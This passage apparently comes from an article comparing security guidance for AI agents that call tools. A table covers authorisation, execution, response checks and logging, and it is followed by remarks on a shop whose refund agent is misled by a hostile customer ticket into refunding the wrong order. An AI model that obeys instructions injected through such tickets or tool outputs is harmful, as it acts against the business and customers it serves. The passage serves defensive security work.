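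| Authorisation | Minimum privileges; signed messages that expire | Minimum scopes, short-lived tokens and policy languages | Servers must control access; OAuth is optional | A valid token accompanies a bad refund |
| Execution | Check arguments in context; sandbox tools; filter outgoing traffic | Strict input checks; isolation stronger than containers | Servers must validate inputs and limit call rates | A well-formed argument names the wrong order |
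| Response | Check length and keywords; look for injections | Detect injections; use strict schemas | Servers must sanitise outputs; clients should validate results | An ordinary sentence misleads the model |
| Records | Log parameters, identities and hashes of results | Log the prompt behind each call | Basic guidance on logging | The shop finds the error after paying |

Some of these controls, such as signatures and short-lived tokens, don't protect against a hostile ticket. The NSA recommends blocking or restricting parameters that may come from a user or whose source is unclear, which addresses that problem more directly. The shop can't block order numbers, because they usually come from the customer's ticket, but it can accept only those that belong to that customer.

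Both documents predate the July 2026 specification, so an organization that follows them still has to add protection for newer features such as state handles.
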